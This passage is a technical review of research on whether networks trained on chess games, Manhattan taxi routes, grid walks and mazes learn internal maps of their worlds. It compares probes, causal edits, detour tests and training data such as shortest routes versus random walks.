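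The details of a recurrent design also matter more on random games than on human ones. At each move, SLiCE updates its memory in blocks of eight numbers that can affect one another, while a simpler version updates each number separately. The largest simple version gets 99.3 per cent of human positions right, but only 91.3 per cent of random positions at human length, compared with 96.6 per cent for the full version. The simple version's smaller parameter count does not explain the gap, since a full version with only two-thirds as many parameters as the simple one scores 94.4 per cent. Walker and Lyons trained each final network only once, so small differences between designs could be due to chance.

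All these networks learned from the same human games and labels, so only their size and design can explain why some handle random positions so much better. Human games are evidently enough to teach a network to update the board in nearly all positions from random games of ordinary length. A network that gets almost every human position right may not have learned this well, and testing it only on human games would not reveal the problem.

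### Weak play after random openings

The results for playing strength look much worse. Against the weakest Stockfish, the larger of Karvonen's two next-token networks lost most of its strength after 20 random opening moves, and adding a skill vector recovered about half of the loss. His smaller network's score fell from 50 to 16 per cent, and the vector raised it to 31. Luck in the random openings cannot explain these losses, because if the random moves had only given one side or the other a winning position, the scores would have moved towards 50 per cent.

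Karvonen made the skill vector by averaging the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The vector helped much more after random moves than in normal games, as expected if the network plays badly after random moves because it is imitating weak players. From the normal starting position, the vector raised the scores by only 3 and 5 percentage points. Karvonen suggests the gain was small because the average player in the training games was already stronger than the network.

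Subtracting the vector gave further evidence that a network can play badly and still track the board. In games from the normal starting position, the subtraction cut the two networks' scores to 12 and 6 per cent, but Karvonen chose the size of these edits so that over 98 per cent of moves stayed legal.

The rest of the loss may remain because the vector is a crude way to restore skill, or because the networks also track unusual boards less well. Balogh and Jelasity found higher failure rates after random openings, which would suggest the second explanation. Knowing how accurately Karvonen's probes read the board after random moves would help to decide between the two, but he did not report this.

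Good strategy may also fail to carry over to unusual positions, even when a network receives the current position as input. Mészáros and colleagues tested their network of this kind on Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. In full games, 99.4 per cent of its moves were legal, compared with 99.9 per cent in ordinary chess. But in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it placed fifth, down from third in ordinary chess. Its rating against people and programs on Lichess hardly changed, perhaps because human players also rely on familiar openings.

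### Knowing which moves are legal

In Chess-World-Model, a network receives only legal moves, and to update the board it usually just has to move whatever stands on the start square to the end square. It could do this without learning that bishops move diagonally, so even a perfect score would not show that it knows which moves are legal. Testing that knowledge requires having networks choose their own moves.

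When Mészáros and colleagues tested their network on single positions, it chose a legal move in 96 to 97 per cent of unfamiliar starting positions and in 99.6 per cent of puzzles that had, for example, more queens than a player starts with. All four failures in the puzzles were moves of a pinned piece that would have exposed the network's own king. The puzzles contained 342 cases with a pinned piece on the board, so the network usually chose a legal move even in these.

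General-purpose language models have done much worse. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models a written description of a position and asked for the best move. With reasoning at its lowest setting, Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2 per cent of well-known opening positions, 8.2 per cent of positions reached by 20 random moves, and 51.6 per cent of boards with randomly placed pieces. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 per cent, although the last figure includes many answers that hit the length limit. GPT-5 proposed far fewer illegal moves when it reasoned more, so the high rates partly reflect the low reasoning setting.

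Random positions may also be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. A player can easily start in check, where most moves are illegal. In one such position, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 both overlooked the check. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their three kinds of position differ tactically, and they could not examine the models' training data.

Researchers can control the training data for small networks, but the datasets they compare may still differ in more than one way. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained one network on positions from chess puzzles and another on positions from games between versions of Stockfish. On new checkmate puzzles, the first network made legal moves 98.5 per cent of the time and the second 28.3 per cent. Tang concludes that the distribution of training positions is a dominant factor. But the puzzle set had 13.3 million positions and the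 Stockfish set only about 55,000, so the shortage of data could explain much of the second network's failure.

Marosi and Antal's networks, trained only on games without checks, provide a better-controlled test. These networks could often distinguish a legal move from an illegal one in check positions, but they still assigned much of their probability to illegal moves. At the first check of a new game, they assigned only 45 to 52 per cent of their probability to legal moves, compared with 85 to 91 per cent for networks trained on all games.

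In a related experiment, a network read complete games, but training ignored its predictions whenever a player was in check. Afterwards, it gave 48 per cent of its probability in these positions to moves that would have been legal without the check. Marosi and Antal then trained it on replies to checks too. After less than 1 per cent of the data that a new network would need to learn these replies, a third of the network's probability had moved away from moves that ignored the check. Its ranking of the legal replies did not change, so it seems to have already learned which replies were good and mainly needed to learn that the others were illegal.

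This quick learning did not extend to every kind of check. Marosi and Antal took a network trained on games without checks and trained it on 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which can never be blocked. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57 to 90 per cent on new knight checks, but fell from 39 to 35 per cent in positions where the only legal replies were to block the check. The same number of blocking examples raised the probability to 89 per cent in those positions, but did not help with knight checks. The network had learned to answer the kind of check in its examples, but not the general rule that a move must not leave the king under attack.

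## What do random walks and shortest routes teach about a city?

A street map is a harsher test of data from skilled behavior than chess is, because a driver who always takes the shortest route never makes a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues compared training on shortest routes through Manhattan with training on random walks, and the random walks gave much better results.

### Three sets of routes

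Vafa and colleagues started from 15 million taxi rides and kept 3.4 million after removing duplicates and rides outside Manhattan. They moved each pick-up and drop-off point to the nearest intersection, which gave 2.9 million different shortest routes. These cover about 14 per cent of the 21 million possible origin-destination pairs.

For the noisy shortest routes, the 50 rounds of random lengthening produced 31 million different routes, about ten for each original one. The length added to a street averages the street's own length and varies little. If lengths are in metres, a 100-metre street gains 100 metres on average, with a standard deviation of only 10. Over a route of 40 such streets, the standard deviation is about 63 metres in a total of 8,000, or less than 1 per cent. The noise therefore mostly changes which route is shortest among those that were almost equally short to begin with.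 It is far too small to make a driver take the winding street on the four-corner map.

The third set consists of the 91 million random walks. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion on each set, and kept whichever predicted unseen routes better. They kept the small network for the shortest routes and the large one for the other two sets, so the three networks differ in size as well as in the kind and amount of training data.

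### Good drivers with poor maps

All three networks do well on the usual tests, which are the first three rows of this table.

| Measure | Untrained | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal top predictions | 3% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Current intersection read correctly by a linear probe | 10% | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Legal routes, no detours | – | 99% | 96% | 99% |
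| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes is also very good at finding them. For pairs of intersections that were not the origin and destination of any training route, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. However, many of these test routes may have appeared in training as parts of longer routes, because every stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route. A single training route with 38 turns contains the shortest routes between 741 pairs of intersections.

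The network trained on random walks passes the compression test for half of the pairs of histories, and the one trained on shortest routes for only a tenth. On the distinction test, the network trained on random walks is almost perfect, while the other two miss at least three quarters of the continuations that would distinguish different states.

The threshold may partly explain the low distinction recall, because even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises recall only slightly, to 0.29 for shortest routes and 0.34 for noisy ones, while the random-walk network still scores 0.97.

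Poor compression scores are harder to explain this way. The best route onward depends only on the current intersection and the destination, so a network that tracked both should produce the same continuation after any two histories that share them. But the histories in this test are random walks, unlike the routes used to train the two shortest-route networks. Vafa and colleagues also found that the network trained on shortest routes scored worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

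### Detours

The detour test uses no threshold. The table shows Vafa and colleagues' figures for the share of routes that were legal all the way to the destination. The first figure in each cell is for random detours, and the second is for detours to the legal turn that the network ranked lowest.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
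| 0% | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| 75% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.74 / 0.51 |

The average shortest route in the training data has about 38 turns. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 68 per cent of routes that long would contain no detour. The network completed 69 per cent of its routes legally, so it seems to have failed on nearly every route with a detour. The noisy routes average about 52 turns, and about 59 per cent of routes that long would have no detour. That is close to the 52 and 64 per cent that the second network completed. Judging by the standard errors, each figure is based on about 100 routes, so small differences between these two networks could be due to chance.

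Like the Othello network trained on random games, the random-walk network easily handles occasional detours, which resemble its training data. Its success rate drops to 74 per cent under the heaviest random detours, but if these routes run to about 80 turns, that is only about one illegal turn in 270.

### What shortest routes leave out

A small grid shows what shortest-route data leave out. It has nine intersections in three rows of three, joined by 12 two-way streets. Suppose first that the blocks differ slightly in length, so that any two intersections have only one shortest route between them. Every street appears in the data, because each is the shortest way between its two ends. But the data show only one turn for each combination of current intersection and destination. The 9 × 8 = 72 combinations allow 192 legal turns in total, so 120 never appear.

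Now suppose that all the north-south streets and the two streets along the top row are one kilometre long, while the other four east-west streets are winding and six kilometres long. A driver can get from one end of a winding street to the other by going up to the top row, along it and back down, which is three kilometres from the middle row and five from the bottom row. Shortest routes therefore never use the four winding streets.

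| Data | Streets that appear | Legal turns that appear, counted separately for each destination |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes, similar blocks | 12 of 12 | 72 of 192 |
| Shortest routes, four winding streets | 8 of 12 | 72 of 192 |
| Enough random walks on either map | 12 of 12 | 192 of 192 |

Manhattan is probably more like the grid with similar blocks, since few of its streets wind enough for another route to be shorter. The shortest-route data also contain about 110 million turns, an average of 11,000 for each street segment, but taxis use some segments far more than others. O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets*, modelled taxis as taking the shortest route to one random destination after another, with a preference for places they had visited before. The model reproduced the pattern in real Manhattan taxi data,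 where a few segments carry much of the traffic and many carry very little. A random-walk model spread the traffic much too evenly to fit. O'Keeffe and colleagues also found segments that no taxi in their data used.

Missing turns probably do more damage than missing streets. A detour in Manhattan will usually lead onto a street that the network has seen many times on other routes, yet one detour normally makes it fail. The network has not seen that street combined with the earlier part of the route. On a grid of similar blocks, a driver taking the shortest route from the north-west corner to the north-east corner never starts by going south. If a detour forces this turn, the network has to continue from a history unlike any in its training data, even though it has seen other drivers set out for the same destination from the intersection it has just reached. Counting the streets missing from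 the shortest-route data would help confirm this explanation.

If missing turns are the problem, further training on the same shortest routes should not help much. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a new network of the smaller size on these routes for 30 passes. It scored almost the same as the original, with a compression precision of 0.11, a distinction recall of 0.21 and 69 per cent of routes legal with 1 per cent detours. Making the network predict eight tokens ahead and matching its activations to those at later steps raised compression precision only to 0.14 and the share of legal routes to 73 per cent.

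Longer training on random walks appears to help more. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that the original network's single pass through the walks was not enough for performance to level off. The paper's own ordinary next-token network was trained for six passes and scored 0.65 for compression. Some of the original network's failures may therefore come from too little training rather than from anything missing in the walks.

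### Drawing the map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They picked 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination and had the network generate a route for each. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and no streets, then works through the routes one turn at a time:

1. If the new map already has a street leaving the current intersection in the right direction, the algorithm follows it.
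2. If not, but the real map has one, it adds the real street.
3. If neither map has one, it invents a street to some intersection within half a mile. It chooses the one that lets the route continue longest before it needs another invented street.

The algorithm abandons a route if adding a new street would give an intersection more than four exits, or if the route doesn't end at its destination. A network that made only legal turns would produce a map with only real streets.

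The map for the random-walk network contained many false streets. Some had a north-west label but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. Allowing eight exits per intersection, or streets up to a mile long, did not produce a coherent map either.

These routes were harder than those in the usual tests. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random pairs were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with nine in the training data. The share of valid routes fell from over 95 per cent to between 65 and 80 per cent, depending on the network. But Vafa and colleagues also drew maps from 50,000 routes per network between pairs like those in training, and these maps contained impossible streets too.

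A network with a perfect map might still make occasional random mistakes, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether such mistakes could explain the false streets. They took legal routes and mislabelled one random turn in 20 per cent of them, matching the share of invalid routes from the random-walk network. The map drawn from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the network's map was. They concluded from this and the failures on the compression test that even the random-walk network had no coherent map of Manhattan.

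The control rules out isolated mistakes, but the network could still have an accurate map and lose track of its position on it. When the experimenters change one label, the rest of the route still fits the real streets, so a single invented street can often repair it. A network that loses track of its position may keep producing turns that would be legal somewhere else, and the algorithm may then have to invent several streets for one error. The algorithm also ignores compass direction when it chooses where an invented street ends, so it is partly responsible for the impossible orientations. Errors in the routes therefore cannot show whether the map or the tracking is at fault. Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk network's activations and attribute the errors to the tracking.

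## What is inside the route models?

Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the large network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks. The network uses this map to choose its turns. The networks trained on shortest routes look very different inside.

### Reading and moving the taxi

For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting direction in activation space serves as the intersection's code. To read the network's position during a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of the intersections.

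They then used a causal edit, which they call teleportation, to test whether the network uses these codes. Suppose a taxi is at X, one block west of its destination, so it should go east. Another intersection, T, is one block south of the destination, so a taxi there should go north. They subtracted the code for X from the activations and added the code for T, without changing the list of moves. If the network relies on the code, its prediction should change from E to N. In 200 scenes of this kind, the network predicted the correct move for T 93 per cent of the time after the edit, compared with 8 per cent when they added the code for a random intersection instead and zero without an edit. In a larger set of nearly 25,000 scenes, the edit worked in most trials for 94 per cent of the 4,202 intersections they could test.

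A map also needs streets, so the researchers trained eight probes, one for each compass direction, to predict the code of the intersection that a turn in that direction would lead to. They tested the probes at intersections the probes had not been trained on. For 89.2 per cent of legal turns, including turns the taxi did not take, the closest of the 4,516 codes to the probe's prediction was the right one.

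The network seems to keep a running estimate of its position instead of recomputing it from the list of moves. When the researchers removed the position codes from all earlier steps of rides 27 to 34 moves long, they could read the current intersection only 14.8 per cent of the time, down from 99.8 per cent. Keeping the codes from the last six steps brought this back to 91.7 per cent. Removing information about the taxi's moves had little effect.

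### The goal compass

An intersection's code raises the probability of every legal turn there, so the network needs other information to choose among them. Beckmann and colleagues sorted rides into 16 groups by the direction of the destination, averaged the activations in each group, and found a plane in which the angle gives the bearing to the goal. They call this the goal compass. Its median error on new rides was 18 degrees.

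The network also uses the compass to choose its moves. When the researchers set the compass to an arbitrary bearing for up to 12 moves, the taxi travelled in roughly that direction, again with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, at least 99.5 per cent of moves were still legal, but the network reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away only 23 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent. The network's ability to make legal moves is therefore largely separate from its ability to head for the destination.

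The network was trained on random walks, and its own routes normally wander too. Between points 10 to 25 moves apart, they were 3.7 times as long as the shortest routes. Subtracting a single direction from the activations cut this ratio to 1.26, and 89 per cent of the routes still ended at the destination. The network had evidently learned enough from random walks to produce fairly direct routes.

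### Overlapping codes

Each layer of the network represents a step with 1,600 numbers, so it has at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. The network has codes for more than 4,500 intersections, so these codes have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) explains that this overlap causes interference. The more two directions point the same way, the more likely one is to appear active when only the other should be.

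The codes in the route network are even more crowded than this requires, with 90 per cent of their variation in 244 dimensions. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees. At that angle, activating one code with a strength of 100 also activates the other with a strength of 67.

Interference does the most harm when the signal for the true position is weak. Suppose this signal has a strength of 360. A wrong code that has an overlap of 0.65 with the true one already has a strength of 0.65 × 360 = 234, so random noise has to add only 126 to make it the stronger of the two. A nearly unrelated code, with an overlap of 0.08, would need 331, but only 157 if the true signal fell to 171. These strengths and overlaps are typical of two groups of errors that Beckmann and colleagues measured. In the first group, the network briefly mistakes its position for a similar one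 and recovers. In the second, it loses its place entirely and makes an illegal turn.

Overlap can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference between correlated features can reinforce the signal instead of acting as noise. In the route network, mistakes are often harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes. For 91 per cent of intersections, the code is closer to the average for its own set of legal turns than to the average for any other set. If the network confuses two intersections with similar codes, it will usually still make a legal turn, and its memory of recent positions can then correct the mistake. The Othello networks also seemed to group boards by their legal moves, which looked like a defect in their case, but the route network has this kind of grouping and an accurate map.

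### Deep in a ride and far from the goal

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test used to reconstruct the maps, in which the network generates routes between random pairs of intersections. About 8.5 per cent of the routes included an illegal turn. In just over half of these errors, the strongest position code belonged to the wrong intersection. In another quarter, the right code was strongest, but wrong codes together still promoted an illegal turn. Removing the noise from the position codes reduced the probability of illegal turns by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of error.

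The position signal normally gets stronger as a ride goes on and weaker with distance from the destination. It drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such states make up 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary random walks but 5.4 per cent of those in the test, where they account for 57 per cent of the illegal turns. The destination itself affects the signal. When a distant destination replaced a nearby one in 800 unfinished rides, the signal weakened in 86.5 per cent of them, although the taxi had made the same moves to the same place.

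These errors fit the coverage hypothesis. The world state in this task includes the destination, and random walks, though they cover the streets well, rarely combine a late point in a ride with a distant destination. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more rides that do, but they have not tried it.

They did test whether the map still works when the network gets help with its position. After every move, they added the code for the true intersection to the activations:

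| Test | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Routes with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Routes that reach the destination despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression precision | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The edit removed about two thirds of the failures in the first test, which is good evidence that the map is usable. It removed only a quarter of the failures in the detour test and a third in the compression test. In some of the remaining detour failures, the network stops in the wrong place rather than making an illegal turn. The edit changed only one layer and may have been too weak, but these results do not show that position errors explain most of the failures in the two harder tests.

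### What the compression test measures

The low compression score had been one of the main reasons to doubt that the random-walk network had a map. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that led to the same intersection and destination. The network failed the test on 94 pairs, but the researchers could read the correct intersection from the network after both histories in every pair. The two histories had led to the same place on the internal map, so the failures must have arisen later.

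The test requires the network to continue all the way to the destination, which may be very far away. To see how much this matters, the researchers took 60 pairs of 12-move histories and changed only the destination:

| Moves to the destination | Typical length of continuation | Pairs that pass | Illegal turns per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 moves | 98% | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 62 moves | 93% | 0.11 |
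| 31–45 | 83 moves | 70% | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 86 moves | 40% | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 85 moves | 17% | 9.18 |

Longer continuations give the network more chances to fail. But the continuations in the last three rows are almost equally long, and the pass rate still falls from 70 to 17 per cent, so distant destinations must make the individual steps harder. This experiment supports Beckmann and colleagues' conclusion that the test mostly measures how well the network handles difficult rides.

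A network can also score fairly high when it has learned almost nothing. One that Beckmann and colleagues trained themselves scored 0.40 after 200 training steps, when only 2 per cent of its routes were legal. It treated equivalent histories alike, but continued them incorrectly.

The original verdict still holds by its own standard. Vafa and colleagues count a world as recovered only if the network allows exactly the legal continuations after every history, and this network does not. The internal evidence changes the explanation for that failure, but it applies only to the random-walk network. Low scores for the other two networks could still mean that their maps are poor.

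### Direction without a map

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest routes. They built each network's codes from its own training rides and tested them on new rides of the same kind, so an unfamiliar kind of route cannot explain the poor results.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
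| Intersections where teleportation works in most trials | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets a probe recovers | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose exact set of legal turns is readable | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when the researchers steer the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

All three networks have a usable compass, since their errors are below the 90 degrees or so that a compass with no effect would give. Only the random-walk network has a good map by these measures. Training on goal-directed routes seems to have taught the other two which way to head without teaching them the streets in a form they could use elsewhere. This would explain why a single detour usually makes them fail.

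The route models must contain more than a compass, because the shortest-route network finds the exact shortest route 97 per cent of the time despite Manhattan's one-way streets and dead ends. It must also contain some information about the streets, perhaps as memorised stretches of route or in a form that these tests miss.

The tests appear to miss some information about position, so the figure of 12.7 per cent understates how much the activations contain. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route network, the method based on averages identified the current intersection only 54 per cent of the time, while a trained probe identified it 92 per cent of the time. On shortest routes, a taxi's location, heading and destination tend to be correlated, so the average activations for an intersection probably mix all three.

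However, the network may make little use of that extra information. Teleportation worked in 20.5 per cent of scenes with the probe's directions and in 35.5 per cent with the cruder averages. In the terms used for Othello and chess, the shortest-route network's weak representation of its position is fairly good, but its strong representation is poor.

The street scores also depend on how easily position can be read, because a probe that cannot identify the taxi's current intersection will have trouble predicting where a turn leads. At intersections left out of the probes' training, a probe for the current intersection was right only 50 per cent of the time for shortest routes and 33 per cent for noisy ones, compared with over 99 per cent for random walks. The measure of legal turns has a different bias, because it counts a turn as legal only if the network gives it a probability above 3 per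 cent. A turn onto a street that shortest routes rarely use may fall below this threshold even if the network represents the street.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain gaps of 66 to 87 percentage points. Network size does not seem to explain the gap for the noisy routes either, because the noisy-route network has the same design as the random-walk network. The noisy-route network also trained for longer, going through its 1.7 billion tokens five times, for a total of 8.4 billion, while the random-walk network went through its 4.7 billion once. But the random walks contain about three times as many different sequences, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of the number of distinct examples.

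The way these abilities develop suggests what the shortest routes lack. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on random walks and tested it along the way:

| Measure | Random walks, 1,500 steps | Random walks, 300,000 steps | Shortest routes, finished network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass error | 24.6° | 18.3° | 25.8° |
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 8.8% | 99.6% | 12.7% |
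| Streets a probe recovers | 20.5% | 82.6% | 23.5% |
| Exact set of legal turns readable | 86.8% | 98.8% | 18.1% |

On three of the four measures, the finished shortest-route network resembles a random-walk network that has completed half a per cent of its training. The random-walk network later learns the individual intersections. Vafa and colleagues trained the shortest-route network until it began to overfit, so more passes through the same routes would probably not have improved it much. On the fourth measure, the random-walk network is already far ahead after 1,500 steps, as expected from the loss argument, because random walkers take every legal turn. The resemblance is only suggestive, though, because the two networks differ in design.

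### Training a network to predict its own activations

The training task also influences the map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* added a second task, called next-latent prediction, to training on the random walks. A small extra network predicts the main network's final activations at each step from those at the previous step and the latest token. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error, but it treats the activations being predicted as a fixed target. Otherwise, the main network could make the task trivial by producing the same activations at every step. The small network is no longer needed after training.

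The paper proves that if a network does both tasks perfectly, its current activations must contain everything in the history that helps predict the rest of the sequence. The activations give the correct probabilities for the next token, and together with that token they determine the next activations. Starting from the current activations alone, repeating these two steps therefore gives the correct probabilities for the whole rest of the sequence.

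On the Manhattan walks, the new task not only improved compression and performance under detours, as described earlier, but also reduced the effective number of dimensions in the final activations from 160 to 53. Some of this may come simply from predicting further ahead. A network trained to predict several future tokens did equally well under detours and used 58 dimensions, though its compression score did not improve.

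Beckmann and colleagues compared the next-latent network with an ordinary one of the same design, trained on the same walks for the same time. A probe could recover 94.8 per cent of streets from the next-latent network and 81.9 per cent from the ordinary one. The next-latent network had its position wrong in 0.24 per cent of steps, compared with 0.56 per cent for the ordinary network. Behaviour improved much less, with routes containing no illegal turn rising from 96.7 to 97.3 per cent, and success under detours to the least likely legal turn rising from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

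A second test of the streets gave the opposite result. The researchers inserted an intersection's code, supplied a move and checked which code grew most. In the ordinary network, the correct next intersection was among the top five for 39.7 per cent of streets, compared with 17.5 per cent in the next-latent network. The researchers trust the probe more, partly because scores on the second test fell during training while other signs of a map improved, and partly because they expect next-latent training to encourage a network to learn streets. The second reason assumes part of what the tests were meant to find out.

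These experiments cannot show whether next-latent prediction would make up for narrow data, because all the Manhattan networks trained this way learned from random walks. The proof does not settle this either, because it guarantees only a summary good enough to predict more sequences like those in training, and shortest routes can be predicted without the whole map. For example, a network trained on shortest routes through the four-corner map could not learn about the street between A and D by predicting its own activations. The method might still help a network track its position on the streets it has seen.

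The nearest evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, whose related method brought only small gains on the Manhattan shortest routes. They also found that training a model to predict further ahead can create false connections. In a world with only two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E, a simple model trained to predict two steps ahead strengthened a step from A to D that never occurs. C and D both lead to E, so learning that C was a good step from A also made D look like one. Zhong and colleagues therefore matched the model's forecasts to its actual later activations, much as next-latent prediction does. Training a next-latent network on the shortest routes and repeating the intersection and street tests would show how much of the missing map a better training task can supply.

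## Can goal-directed training build a map?

The networks trained on shortest routes through Manhattan had a usable compass but a poor map. Goal-directed training may generally have this effect, or the cause may be that Manhattan's streets are the same in every example, so a network can rely on memorised stretches of route. We can separate these explanations by looking at networks that learned to find paths through small worlds that change with each example.

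### Random walks and shortest paths in small grids

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer with 124 million parameters, on walks through 4×4 grids. Each place in a grid has an arbitrary two-letter name, and a walk alternates between names and directions, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names change with every sequence, so the network has to infer where each place is from the walk itself.

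- The random-walk network learned to predict random walks of 120 steps.
- The shortest-path network read a tour that visited all 16 places exactly once. It then received a start and a goal, and learned to produce a shortest path between them.
- The hybrid network began as a copy of the finished shortest-path network. It then practised the same task with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in place of the tour.

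Training scored the shortest-path and hybrid networks only on the paths they produced, so even the hybrid never learned to predict a random walk.

The random-walk network got 98.3 per cent of next steps right on 5×5 grids after training only on smaller ones. The shortest-path network was always right on its usual task, but it solved only 3.6 per cent of tests that required going straight across a 5×5 grid, and none in which the grid description had an unfamiliar length. The hybrid solved 78 per cent of the straight crossings. Across all path types, it averaged 42 per cent on 5×5 grids and 17 per cent on 6×6 grids. The random-walk network's score is not comparable with the others, because producing one legal step is much easier than producing a whole path.

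In the random-walk network, a linear probe recovered a place's coordinates best at layer 8, where it explained 93 per cent of their variation, up from 15 per cent at layer 1. The last layers instead grouped places by the moves they allow, as the Othello and Manhattan networks also did. The shortest-path network had nearly the same activations for places that mirror each other across the middle of the grid. The hybrid network had a noisy, grid-like arrangement of places in its early and middle layers, but it never became a clean grid.

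Baumgartner and colleagues then tested through which layers each network relies on the activations at earlier direction words. They set all of these activations to zero at the input to each layer in turn. When the random-walk network had to name the place where a closed loop of 4 to 12 steps ended, its accuracy was near zero if they erased the activations at an early layer, but 100 per cent if they did so at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the network had evidently moved the necessary information elsewhere. For a simple step there and back, it no longer relied on the direction words by layer 2.

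The two networks trained on shortest paths recovered only gradually across layers, and they still depended on the direction words in the late layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that both keep recomputing position from the list of moves. On this measure, the hybrid's extra training improved its behaviour without changing how it computes position.

The test does not fully support this conclusion. A transformer can store the results of its computations at earlier words in the sequence, so erasing the direction words also erases anything stored there, which could include a map. The tasks differed too, since the random-walk network had to name one place and the others had to produce a whole path. The random-walk network also predicted more steps during training, about 240 million compared with about 48 million for the shortest-path network, whose paths average four places.

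In one sense, the shortest-path network must contain a map of each familiar grid. A tour of all 16 places uses only 15 of the grid's 24 streets, so the network must infer the other nine. An experimenter could recover all 24 by having it produce the path between every pair of places, much as Richens and colleagues recover a model from an agent's choices. Their theorem does not specify how the agent stores or uses the model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world or choose partly at random, although random choices make the recovered model less accurate.

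### Mazes written into the prompt

Knowing the direction to the goal is much less useful in a maze. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023) gives an example on a 6×6 grid where the start and goal are five squares apart but the only path between them visits 24 squares. The network receives the maze as a shuffled list of its 35 open connections, followed by the start, the goal and the path.

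Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained a 12-layer network on five million mazes in this format and scored it only on the path. Linear probes could then recover over 90 per cent of the walls from its activations at a single token, the marker that opens the path. During training, the probes and the network's solutions improved most at about the same time. But on 7×7 mazes, larger than the densely connected ones in its training data, the network's path reached the goal 98 per cent of the time and was entirely legal, with no moves through walls, in only 30 per cent of mazes.

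Those probes could not show whether the network used its map. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two newer networks. In the first layer, attention heads copied the two squares of each connection onto the semicolon that follows it in the list. The researchers found features for individual connections using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. When they switched on the feature for a connection that the maze did not have, the network often changed its path as if the opening were there. Removing connections this way worked less well. One of the networks represented each connection with a pair of features, and switching on only the more specific of the two still worked in 35 per cent of cases.

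Training on shortest paths therefore taught these networks to represent a layout and use it. However, the prompt lists every connection, so a feature that represents a connection is little more than a copy of the input, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues' networks had to infer unlisted streets.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also trained a smaller network on mazes without forks, where it mostly had to follow a corridor, and their probes found no clear map in it. *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster about the same two networks, concludes that world models do not form in transformers that only need to follow paths. The comparison is weak support for such a general claim. The corridor network had an eighth as many parameters as the other network, saw fewer examples, and had to predict the shuffled list of connections as well as the path. It also got the path exactly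 right in only 38 per cent of 6×6 corridor mazes. It did have an attention head that picks out the squares connected to the current one, which is most of what following a corridor requires.

### A code for unfamiliar graphs

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks to produce shortest paths in graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. Each prompt listed the graph's links in random order, with new node labels each time, and training scored only the path. The networks reached 99.42 per cent accuracy on graphs that were not in the training data.

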